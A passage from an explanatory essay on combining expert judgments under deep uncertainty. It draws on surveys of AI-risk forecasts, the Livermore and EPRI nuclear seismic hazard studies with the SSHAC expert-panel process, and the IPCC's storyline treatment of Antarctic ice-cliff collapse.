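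With ten questions, on average one true answer should fall outside the expert's range. If two do, one above and one below, and the other eight split evenly around the expert's middle estimates, the calibration score is 0.83. The score falls to 0.10 with four outside and 0.002 with six, if the answers are again split evenly. Cooke multiplies this score by another for how narrow and informative the ranges are, excludes experts whose calibration is below a cut-off, and takes a weighted average of the rest. Because overconfidence lowers the score so sharply, one or two good performers often get most of the weight.

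The method needs test questions that resemble the real one, and for theories of consciousness there are hardly any. Researchers have no way to check an expert's answer about whether a chicken is conscious, for example. They could instead ask experts to predict the results of experiments, such as whether anaesthetics at clinical doses weaken superradiance in microtubules. But an expert might predict laboratory results well and still be wrong about which physical processes produce experience.

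Checking whether very small credences are accurate takes very many tests. Suppose one expert gives each of fifty unlikely events a 0.1% chance, another gives each of them a 1% chance, and none of the fifty happens. That outcome had a 95% chance if the first expert was right and a 61% chance if the second was, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, even though the experts' credences differ by a factor of ten.

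Forecasts about AI progress are much easier to test, because they can be checked within a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-term questions. They spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

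The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well overall. But *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the institute, reports that both groups underestimated AI, especially the superforecasters. Language models scored far higher than expected on several standard tests. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%.

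An analyst who had trusted the groups equally could use this result to change their weights. The experts thought the event 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did, so their weight would rise from 50% to 79%, and the pooled chance of extinction would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%. This small change comes from one striking question, whereas the groups did equally well across all 38. Predicting a mathematics result is also quite different from predicting whether people will lose control of AI. The result shows more clearly that the 2022 forecasts are out of date, since both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

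### Who counts as an expert on AI risk

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, presented this as the shared judgement of scientists and experts, though the field was deeply divided. It also notes that the "AI experts" whom politicians consult are a mix of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers. They know different things, and few have any record of predicting catastrophes.

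Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. The overall average was 3.13, slightly towards agreement. Weighting the three groups equally would make it 2.80, slightly towards disagreement. So whether experts on average agree that AI risk is overstated depends on how many people from each group are surveyed.

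Field found that the least worried participants knew the least about AI safety. People may worry more once they understand the arguments, or people who are already worried may read more about them. The most worried participants knew slightly less about machine learning. Among all participants, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as survival and resources. The averages are rough because only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and fewer than a dozen participants were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

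The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. Other participants were asked about the same outcome *as a result of humans losing control of AI*, and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so at least one of these figures doesn't reflect a considered probability.

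Experts' estimates of dates are equally fragile. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The paper leaves open whether the researchers surveyed had learned from events or were following an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks the same panel of experts repeatedly, which shows who changes their mind and when.

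The largest recent exercise used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. For dangerous AI capabilities, it was 21.5%. Financial losses of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did a million deaths, so these numbers are not comparable with estimates of extinction.

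Even assuming sensible precautions, the experts on average gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the risks were independent, a 5% chance for each would imply a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but probably few of the experts worked out what their answers implied together. They divided their probability among five levels of severity, and people who do this tend to put a few percent on every level. Saeri and colleagues say that the averages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

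### What the experts disagree about

If experts disagreed about AI risk mainly because they had different values, new evidence would do little to make them agree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in 493 episodes of a popular technology podcast. They used language models to break down each guest's argument into its premises, including unstated ones, then compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments.

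On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, only 19% about present facts, and 11% about values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually and that good AI systems will protect people from bad ones. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers advanced AI uncontrollable, replied in effect that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether warnings will come in time and whether people can recover from failures. A sudden jump in capability matters so much because it affects both questions.

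Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and a language model that fills in unstated premises may get them wrong. But a very different study reached a similar conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Half of the 22 participants were worried about AI and half were sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues recount that months of discussion produced little agreement, and that the groups differed mainly in their forecasts and their models of how AI would develop.

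Pooling the estimates cannot settle a split like this. The average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%, but neither group believes either number. The average is easier to defend here because the groups have different models of the world, though reporting both groups' figures would be more informative than any single number.

### Deferring to the experts or judging the arguments

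Some writers argue that people should adopt the experts' average. The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become much less sure of their own answer. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes on forecasting, extended this idea in a 2017 essay on epistemic modesty, arguing that a person's own view deserves no special weight just because it is theirs, and that an outsider who saw all the opinions would usually side with the experts.

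There is a mathematical argument too. If $\bar x$ is the average of $n$ estimates $x_i$ and $\theta$ is the truth, then

$$(\bar x - \theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2.$$

The last term can't be negative, so by this measure the average is never further from the truth than the experts typically are. This is a good reason not to pick one expert at random, but it doesn't show that the average is more accurate than a careful reader's judgment, because the formula also holds for a panel that knows nothing about the subject. If all the experts are wrong in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

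Shared errors are a concern in AI. People who worry about catastrophe are more likely than others to become safety researchers rather than stay in ordinary machine learning, so each group partly consists of people who already agreed with it. An outsider also has to decide who the experts are before deferring to them. Field's survey shows that this decision can change the answer, and the decision is hard to make without judging some of the arguments.

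In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that experts often work under bad incentives, and that a careful outsider can sometimes tell when they have gone wrong. One of his examples was Japan's central bank. He had sided with economists who thought its policy was too tight, and when the bank loosened it, the economy improved. But one hand-picked success is weak evidence of how often such judgements fail, and people with hopeless theories are also sure that the experts are wrong.

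Readers have the most reason to trust their own judgment when they have found a specific error that others can check, like the badly connected cable in the neutrino experiment. A general feeling that an argument is convincing is much weaker evidence. A reader with only that feeling could count as one more member of the panel. If the reader's credence is 30%, adding it to those of the thirteen experts above raises the average from 3.9% to 5.8%.

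If every expert deferred to the others, the average would also become less useful. Suppose that ten people study the evidence and arrive at 5% on average, and ninety others adopt their figure. A survey would show a hundred experts in agreement, but it would contain only as much information as the original ten opinions. If new evidence moved the ten to 20% before the others had heard about it, the survey's average would rise only to 6.5%. Experts can avoid this problem by reporting two estimates, one based on their own assessment of the arguments and one that also takes account of everyone else's opinion. Analysts should pool only the first.

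## Earthquake hazard and the dissenting expert

Earthquake experts also disagree about which theories are right, and since the 1980s the analysts who assess nuclear plants have had to turn that disagreement into numbers. They use a *logic tree*, a diagram in which each fork is a question that experts answer differently and each branch is one answer, weighted by how credible it is.

### How a logic tree works

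Suppose an analyst wants to know how often the ground at a plant will shake with an acceleration above 0.2 g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity and enough to cause damage. On one branch, the surrounding region has an earthquake of at least magnitude 5 once a century, and 1 in 500 of those would shake the site that hard. The annual frequency is then $1/100 \times 1/500$, or 2 in 100,000. A full calculation covers every magnitude $m$ and distance $r$, and adds up all the zones that produce earthquakes:

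$$\lambda(a) = \sum_i \nu_i \iint P(A > a \mid m, r)\, f_i(m)\, g_i(r \mid m)\, dr\, dm.$$

Here $\nu_i$ is the yearly number of earthquakes above a minimum size in zone $i$, and $f_i$ and $g_i$ describe how their magnitudes and distances vary. The probability that the shaking $A$ exceeds a level $a$ comes from a *ground-motion model*, which predicts shaking from magnitude and distance. Repeating the calculation for many values of $a$ gives a *hazard curve*, which shows how often the shaking exceeds each level.

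Each path through the tree has its own hazard curve. Suppose experts split 70 to 30 between two maps of earthquake zones, and 60 to 40 between two ground-motion models. The four paths then have weights of 42%, 28%, 18% and 12%. If these paths give annual frequencies of 2, 8, 6 and 24 in 100,000, the weighted mean is about 7 in 100,000. This is the mixture formula for combining theories, in which a minority theory is a branch with a small weight.

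### Two studies of the same plants

In 1982 the US Geological Survey warned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, that large earthquakes might strike along the eastern seaboard. The main worry was that an earthquake like the one in Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 could happen again, there or elsewhere. The Commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research centre, to estimate the hazard at all 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. It also encouraged the industry to do its own study, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which works for power companies, did one covering 56 of the sites.

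Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* reports that Livermore consulted 11 experts on where and how often earthquakes occur and 5 on ground motion. It then calculated the hazard for every pair of experts, one from each group. EPRI consulted six teams of earth scientists about the earthquakes, while its own analysts chose and weighted three ground-motion models.

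The studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude. A panel of the US National Research Council later asked why competent scientists with much the same data had reached such different answers. But when the US Department of Energy tried to reconcile the studies in its *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), it found that their medians generally differed by less than a factor of two.

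Part of the disagreement came from one of Livermore's ground-motion experts, whom official documents identify only as expert 5. There were few recordings of strong earthquakes in the eastern United States, so he had adapted a model from western data. Two outside reviewers questioned how he had derived the model and how well it fitted the available eastern recordings. Livermore described its results as extremely sensitive to his input, especially for plants built on rock.

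Removing expert 5, one of five ground-motion experts, eliminated nearly all of the typical difference between Livermore's and EPRI's median estimates. According to the Department of Energy, Livermore's median estimate of how often shaking would exceed 0.2 g at a typical site was 1.67 times EPRI's with expert 5 and 1.06 times without him. For plants on rock, the ratio fell from 1.75 to 1.02.

Expert 5 had a greater influence on the mean. He took part in 11 of Livermore's 55 pairs, or a fifth of them. If the pairs have equal weight and his produce the highest hazards, his pairs account for all the results above the 80th percentile. Livermore's mean generally lay above the 85th percentile, so it depended heavily on the part of the distribution that he could dominate.

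### Why the mean follows the largest number

Suppose five experts estimate how many times in a million years shaking at a site will exceed 0.2 g. Four say 1, 3, 10 and 30, and the fifth says 3,000. The table shows the effect of giving the fifth expert different weights, with the other four sharing the remaining weight equally.

| Weight of the fifth expert | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 609 | 10 |
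| One hundredth | 41 | 10 |
| Zero | 11 | 3 to 10 |

With equal weights, the fifth expert's estimate accounts for over 98% of the mean. Removing it lowers the mean 55-fold but hardly changes the median. The median would also stay at 10 if he had said 300 or 3 million. Giving his estimate a weight of 1% greatly reduces the mean, but his estimate still accounts for nearly three quarters of it.

A very low estimate has no comparable effect. If the first expert had said one in a billion years instead of one in a million, the mean would still be about 609.

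The Department of Energy's working group concluded that the mean curves from both studies were too unreliable to use directly. It doubted Livermore's highest percentiles, but it thought EPRI might have underestimated the uncertainty in ground motion. The Department's safety criteria required a mean, so the group needed a substitute. Cornell (1991), in *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard*, proposed calculating a substitute mean from the medians, which were more stable, and adding a correction for uncertainty. The working group based its correction on Livermore's results without expert 5.

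Stability is a weak reason to prefer the median when the aim is to prevent disasters. If the fifth expert in the table has even a 1% chance of being right, the expected number of dangerous earthquakes is 41, and a regulator who plans for 10 will underestimate the risk by a factor of four. A better reason to be cautious about the mean is that it can be no more reliable than the branch that dominates it. Analysts should report both figures, identify the branch that contributes most to the mean, and examine that branch most closely.

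### How the questions widened the gap

Expert 5 was only part of the explanation. Even without him, Livermore's 85th percentile was 7 to 9 times its median, compared with 3 to 4.5 times for EPRI, as the Department of Energy also found. Livermore's experts expressed far more uncertainty, and much of it came from how Livermore had questioned them.

Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. If $N$ is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude $m$, seismologists write

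$$\log_{10} N = a - bm.$$

In the 1980s Livermore sent the experts questionnaires that asked for $a$, $b$ and the uncertainty in each. The values of $a$ and $b$ are usually correlated, because a steeper line needs a higher starting point to fit the data. An analyst who combines them as if they were independent can get lines that no expert would draw.

For example, suppose an expert puts $a$ at 4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and $b$ at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best estimate for earthquakes of at least magnitude 7 is one every thousand years. But if the errors are independent, the standard deviation of $\log_{10} N$ is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + (7 \times 0.1)^2}$, or 0.76, which is a factor of nearly six in either direction. If $\log_{10} N$ is normally distributed, the mean of $N$ is 4.7 times the median. If the expert would have accepted a standard deviation of 0.3 for $\log_{10}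 N$, the mean should be 1.3 times the median. In that case, the way the analyst asked the question made the mean 3.7 times too high without changing the expert's best estimate.

In 1992 and 1993 Livermore interviewed its experts again, in person. It showed them what their earlier answers implied and asked how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. The experts' preferred values changed little, but their uncertainties shrank. Together with new ground-motion estimates, this reduced the mean estimated frequency of shaking above 0.2 g by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. Sobel attributes a factor of about 5 to the new earthquake rates and between 1 and 10 to the new ground-motion estimates.

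The National Research Council's panel accepted Livermore's conclusion that the elicitation method had caused the discrepancy, and reported that the remaining differences were small. But by the second round, when the questions changed, the ground-motion experts had also seen newer research and expert 5 had altered his model. The elicitation method probably explains most of the gap, though nobody has cleanly separated its effect from those of the other changes. The agreement that followed also doesn't show that EPRI's lower figures were right.

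### Representing the whole community

The Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI asked seven specialists, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), to work out how such studies should use experts. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) gives the committee's answer. The committee was less confident than the National Research Council's panel that anyone had fully explained the gap, but it agreed that procedure mattered more than earth science.

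The committee separated two roles that earlier studies had often confused. A *proponent* argues for a particular model, while an *evaluator* weighs all the credible models against the evidence. Proponents can present their models and answer questions, but panel members must act as evaluators. The organisers can remove a member who refuses to consider more than one model.

Panel members then give their own view, including their uncertainty, and estimate what the whole community of specialists would think if everyone had studied the same evidence and taken part in the same discussions. A small team called the *technical facilitator/integrator* runs the discussions and combines the results. The team is responsible for showing that the combined results represent the community, which can be much easier than getting everyone to agree on the science.

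In the committee's workshops on ground motion, experts disagreed about which model they would choose if they could use only one, but when they spread weights across several models, their weights were remarkably similar. This suggests that asking people to choose a single view can exaggerate their disagreement. But people may also converge because they are tired or because one person dominates the discussion, and the committee warned against negotiated agreement of this kind.

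Rules for pooling expert judgments usually start by giving each expert equal weight. The committee also preferred equal weights, but only if the panel members are equally credible, have equal access to the evidence and together form a fair sample of their field. A panel of five can easily be unrepresentative.

### One in five or one in a hundred

The committee defined an *outlier expert* as someone whose interpretation is far from everyone else's and who cannot support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. An expert with an unusual view and a good argument is therefore not an outlier.

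*Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) describes an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII would occur throughout the northeastern United States. Intensity XII, the top of the scale, means total destruction. On a panel of five, this expert would get a fifth of the weight. But even he might admit that he was the only one of a hundred specialists who held that view. In that case, Budnitz and colleagues said, his position should get about a hundredth of the weight.

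The organisers can justify this without deciding whether he is right. They only have to ask whether his view is representative, and he has a chance to argue that it is. They can find and count any other specialists who share his view, and if there are none, he has little reason to object to being counted as a hundredth of the community instead of a fifth.

But the share of experts who hold a view can be a poor guide to its probability. In 1930 an accurate survey of American geologists would have given very little weight to the theory that continents move, which turned out to be right. Whether a dissenter meets the second condition for being an outlier also depends on the judgement of the people they disagree with. The committee's method can correct for an unrepresentative panel, but not for a mistake shared by the whole field.

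The advice also affects high and low estimates differently. Budnitz and colleagues saw no need to reduce a dissenter's weight if doing so would barely change the answer, which they noted is usually the case when the dissenter's estimate is low. This saves effort, but if organisers challenge only high estimates, they will remove errors that overstate the hazard and leave those that understate it. Power companies save money when the official hazard is lower, so outsiders have reason to check that low estimates receive the same scrutiny.

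### Criticism, revision and a partial test

The National Research Council panel that reviewed the committee's work liked the idea of using a facilitator and separating roles. But it doubted that experts can assess what their whole community thinks about every relevant question. It also found some of the recommended statistics more sophisticated than the data justified, and suggested that combining opinions by judgement might be at least as valid as using a formula.

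The first criticism is serious because the whole method depends on those assessments. A specialist has usually discussed a question with only a few dozen colleagues, who may not be typical. The hypothetical community is even harder to assess because most of its real members have never seen the evidence the panel has studied.

The official aim has since changed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* call for the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", which shifts the emphasis from who holds a view to whether it can withstand criticism. Under this standard, a lone expert with a sound model has a stronger claim to a branch, while the believer in total destruction would probably get none. But someone still has to decide what is defensible, and the community's blind spots can affect that decision too.

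Hazard studies in several countries, including Switzerland, Japan and South Africa, now use the SSHAC process. American nuclear plants used it to reassess their earthquake hazard after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This wide use shows that regulators find the process workable, but not that its ranges contain the true value as often as they should.

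Later revisions of the hazard estimates provide a rough test of the older studies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had used a reference figure of 1 in 100,000 for the yearly chance that shaking would exceed a plant's design level, based on the median of 29 eastern and central sites. Its *Issue 199* reports that preliminary work by the Geological Survey in 2004 raised this to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion models. That increase is larger than the gap between EPRI's median and its 85th percentile, but within Livermore's wider range. The comparison is loose, because the figures concern somewhat different levels of shaking, but it suggests that EPRI's experts may have been overconfident.

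In August 2011 an earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna nuclear plant harder than its design level, though the plant shut down safely. Over 30 years, 69 sites add up to about 2,000 site-years. If each site's yearly chance of shaking above its design level is 1 in 100,000, the probability of at least one such event in that time is about 2%. At 6.5 in 100,000 it is about 13%, so the likelihood ratio favours the higher figure by about six to one. This calculation treats all sites as equal, but North Anna lies in a more active area than most, so the true ratio is probably smaller.

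Neither of these tests applies directly to the SSHAC process, since the older studies came before it. A direct test would be to have two separate panels assess the same site, then compare their ranges. If the ranges barely overlapped, at least one would be too narrow. Regulators have little incentive to pay for a second panel, because they want a stable figure they can use for years.

### What carries over to AI risk

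Separating proponents from evaluators would help in all three AI cases. Stuart Hameroff, for example, could explain to a panel why quantum states might survive in microtubules, and Max Tegmark could explain why they would not. People with no theory of their own to defend would then set the weights. Rethink Priorities' consciousness panel instead rated each theory from 0 to 10, which gives much less opportunity to test the reasons behind a rating.

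AI risk analysis could also make a mistake much like Livermore's with $a$ and $b$. In the simple model of AI improving its own software, the outcome depends on an exponent that is positive if progress speeds up and negative if it slows down. An expert might give a range from −0.2 to 0.2 and think it narrow. But if the first doubling of capability takes six months, the tenth takes 21 months with an exponent of −0.2 and less than two months with 0.2. It would be better to ask experts what capability they expect in two particular years, and then show them what their answers imply.

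The treatment of outliers is much harder to transfer to AI because it needs a community whose members can be counted. Seismologists can say roughly who the hundred specialists are. With AI, as Field's survey showed, the choice of whom to count as an expert can change which way the average leans. Suppose 20 people defend a theory, making up 1% of a field of 2,000 but 10% of the 200 people who have studied the question closely. If nearly all of the estimated risk comes from that theory, choosing the smaller group makes the total about ten times higher.

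Earthquake experts also use much the same catalogues of past earthquakes and recordings of ground motion, which is why reviewers could compare expert 5's model with eastern records. But AI researchers outside Anthropic can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the company's progress, so a panel of insiders and outsiders would not meet the committee's condition for equal weights.

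Evaluators would find it easier to choose the branches of a logic tree than to weight them. A sudden jump in capability and Orch OR both have informed defenders, but there is no equivalent of the earthquake record for testing a future jump or the link between quantum collapse and experience. Every branch still needs a weight, and evaluators may agree that a theory is defensible without being able to justify any particular number. Climate scientists faced this problem with the collapse of ice cliffs in Antarctica, and reported the possibility without giving it a probability.

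## Ice-cliff collapse in sea-level assessments

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level. At its edges, the ice spreads over the water as floating *ice shelves*, which slow the glaciers behind them. Researchers worry most about Thwaites Glacier, which is about the size of Florida. According to Scientific American, the rock beneath Thwaites slopes downwards inland, and the glacier holds enough ice to raise the world's seas by 0.65 metres.

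According to the theory of *marine ice-cliff instability*, a glacier that ends in the sea could collapse in a chain reaction. If an ice shelf breaks up quickly, for instance because meltwater forces its cracks open, it leaves a bare ice cliff standing in the sea. If the cliff is tall enough, its face would break off under its own weight and expose a new cliff behind it. Where the rock slopes downwards inland, the new cliff may be taller, and the retreat would continue until it reached thinner ice. The Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up within weeks in 2002, but nobody has observed the chain reaction itself.

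### Projections that shrank

In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard added ice-cliff collapse to a model of the whole Antarctic ice sheet. In their model, cliffs began to fail once they stood 80 metres above the sea, and those taller than 100 metres retreated by 10 metres a day. They based this rule on limited observations of two glaciers. In simulations with high greenhouse gas emissions, Antarctica alone raised sea level by up to a metre by 2100 and by more than 15 metres by 2300.

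Tamsin Edwards and colleagues reanalysed DeConto and Pollard's work in 2019. Much higher sea levels in some past warm periods had seemed to support the theory, but they found that a model without cliff collapse could also match those levels. Without cliff collapse, they estimated at most about a 5% chance that Antarctica would add more than 43 centimetres to sea level by 2100. DeConto, Pollard and others kept cliff collapse in their model, but in 2021 they lowered its high-emissions projections to about 35 centimetres by 2100 and 9 metres by 2300.

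Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, tested the theory on Thwaites with three ice-sheet models. They replaced the 2016 rule with one from a detailed simulation of how ice bends and breaks. Under the new rule, cliffs up to 135 metres are stable. Cliffs just above that height retreat only about a metre a day, but the rate rises steeply with height. They removed the glacier's whole ice shelf at once, which leaves the tallest cliffs, and ran the models for a hundred years. In all three, the ice front stayed close to where it started.

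The glacier's faster flow prevented a collapse in two ways. Without the shelf, the glacier sped up by as much as 3 kilometres a year, or about 8 metres a day. Its front can retreat only if ice breaks off faster than new ice arrives, and the cliffs lost at most 6 or 7 metres a day. The faster flow also stretched the ice near the front, which at first thinned by 100 metres a year or more, lowering the cliffs.

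In a second experiment, the researchers forced the glacier back for fifty years into a deeper basin, where the cliffs should be taller, and removed the shelf again. The front retreated slightly and then stopped. They calculated that ice would have to break off 25 times faster to start an unstoppable retreat.

This is good evidence against a cliff collapse at Thwaites this century. Morlighem and colleagues used the highest rates that the new rule allows, but the test was less severe than that suggests. The scientists who developed the rule call it conservative, because real ice probably breaks more easily than the ice in their simulation. The study also covers only one part of Antarctica. It does not rule out *marine ice-sheet instability*, in which a glacier retreats into deeper water and loses ice ever faster without collapsing cliffs.

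*The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea* (2026) examines a cliff-failure rule which predicts that some slow-moving ice fronts more than 80 metres high should be retreating now, but they aren't. In fast-moving glaciers, the retreat begins but soon reverses as the ice deforms and the cliffs get lower. Pearson's *Risk of Marine Ice Cliff Collapse Depends on Upstream Ice Thickness* summarises a study in which sea ice and fallen debris could slow a collapse, while certain patterns of flow could speed it up.

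Cliff collapse therefore remains a minority theory, and its standing has weakened since 2016. Scientists take the broader possibility of rapid ice loss, by whatever route, more seriously. In *Antarctica’s Thwaites Glacier and sea-level rise*, the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, whose researchers spent years studying the glacier, calls a full collapse unlikely in the next few decades but cannot rule out a general collapse of West Antarctica during this century and the next. According to Inside Climate News' *‘Grim Outlook’ for Thwaites Glacier*, the researchers also could not exclude a sea-level rise of six feet (1.8 metres) by 2100. A partial test may come soon, as Developments Today's *Thwaites is approaching another dangerous threshold* (2026) reports that researchers expected the glacier's eastern ice shelf to break up during 2026.

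### A range and a storyline

In 2021, before the Thwaites simulations, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, had to decide how to treat the theory. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) recounts how the IPCC's first three assessments described a large Antarctic contribution this century as unlikely and left rapid ice loss out of their tables. By 2021 the IPCC no longer thought it could estimate the probability of such a contribution. It faced *deep uncertainty*, in which experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities of the outcomes.

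The IPCC's *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* gives a "likely" range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. This range leaves out ice-cliff collapse because it includes only processes that scientists can project with at least medium confidence. The IPCC reports a separate "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" in which ice-cliff collapse and other excluded processes together add more than one further metre by 2100. A *storyline* describes a physically consistent way an outcome could come about, without assigning it a probability.

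The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Report* (2021) describes how sea level could rise by an extra metre. In this scenario, strong warming breaks up the ice shelves of Thwaites and the neighbouring Pine Island Glacier this century, which exposes tall cliffs and starts a chain of collapses. Glaciers also slide faster than most models assume. In Greenland, changes in the weather bring more summers of extreme melting, while algae and dirt darken the ice so that it absorbs more sunlight. The extra metre could come from one or two Antarctic processes at their worst or from several at moderate strength. Because warming drives all these processes, multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate the chance of them happening together.

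The IPCC expects the sea to rise by more than 1.01 metres, the top of its likely range, in every warming scenario over centuries to millennia, and it treats the timing as the main uncertainty. The theory of ice-cliff collapse therefore has an advantage that few minority theories have, because someone who rejects it entirely still has to plan for the same rise, only later.

Keeping the storyline separate protects the central estimate. The likely range did not have to change when DeConto and Pollard cut their projection by about two-thirds, because it had never depended on their model. If the IPCC had given the theory a 10% weight in 2021, it would have had to defend that number against people who preferred 1% or 30%, with hardly any evidence to settle the argument.

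Users must therefore decide how much the storyline matters, usually with less expertise than the scientists who declined to. The IPCC gave them some help with a wider, low-confidence range of 0.63 to 1.61 metres, which comes from a *probability box*. Four methods of projecting ice loss, including one that includes cliff collapse and another based on expert judgement, gave different probability distributions. For each percentile, the box runs from the lowest of the four values to the highest.

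Analysts using a probability box must decide which methods to include, but they don't have to weight them as they would the branches of a logic tree. One extreme model can therefore set the upper edge of the box, no matter how few scientists believe it.

### Complaints from both sides

Sceptics can complain that the IPCC gave one research group's theory a prominent place in the world's most influential climate assessment. Morlighem and colleagues call the high rates of sea-level rise in earlier studies and in the IPCC's storyline "speculative". They point out that all the earlier projections that included cliff collapse came from a single ice-sheet model, which used a simple rule to represent it.

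People who fear a rapid collapse can complain that the IPCC hid the danger by leaving it out of its main range. In 2007, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres, excluding rapid changes in ice flow, and many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case. Readers could make the same mistake with the 2021 range. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, which leaves up to about a one in six chance of a larger rise. But the IPCC calculated the range without the disputed processes. Suppose those processes have a 10% chance of occurring by 2100, and would certainly push the sea above the range. The chance of exceeding it is then $0.9 \times 0.17 + 0.1$, or about 25%.

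The label "low-likelihood" is also awkward because it makes a rough judgement of probability, even though the IPCC explained that it could not robustly quantify the storyline's likelihood. A city engineer needs to know whether "low" means 10% or 0.1%.

Kopp and colleagues, several of whom helped to write the IPCC chapter, defend the approach. They argue that it will make it easier for policymakers to balance the uncertainty scientists can quantify against the uncertainty they can't. They also describe how the information is reduced before people use it. Scientists produce many projections, the IPCC condenses them, and local planning rules often keep only a few sea levels, so a possibility without a number is easily left out.

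Some planners have given the high-end figures a lot of weight. California's 2018 guidance included an extreme scenario of about 3 metres by 2100, based on fears of a rapid Antarctic collapse, and recommended considering it for critical infrastructure. The 2024 edition dropped that scenario, and its highest figure is about 2 metres. US federal agencies had dropped a 2.5-metre scenario two years earlier. London's plan for the Thames prepares for 90 centimetres by 2100, but also describes what to build if the rise is heading for as much as 2.7 metres. An engineer who built to California's 2018 figure may have wasted money, while London can adjust its schedule if the science changes.

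### One sea wall, two methods

Suppose a city must choose between a low wall that costs $1 billion and protects against a one-metre rise in sea level, and a high wall that costs $3 billion and protects against two metres. If the sea rises higher than the chosen wall can handle, flooding will cost $50 billion. For simplicity, assume the rise will be between one and two metres if the ice-cliff storyline comes true, and below one metre otherwise. All the figures are invented and ignore interest.

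If the storyline has probability $p$, the low wall's expected cost is $1 + 50p$ billion dollars, while the high wall costs 3 billion dollars either way. The high wall is therefore better if $p$ is above 4%. At 10%, the low wall's expected cost is 6 billion dollars, so the city should build the high wall. Suppose the city then learns of the Thwaites simulations and judges such a result three times as likely if the storyline is false as if it is true. Its credence falls from 10% to 3.6%, which lowers the low wall's expected cost to 2.8 billion dollars, so the city should build the low wall. The method gives clear answers and shows how evidence should change them, but here the answer depends on whether the credence is just above or just below 4%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

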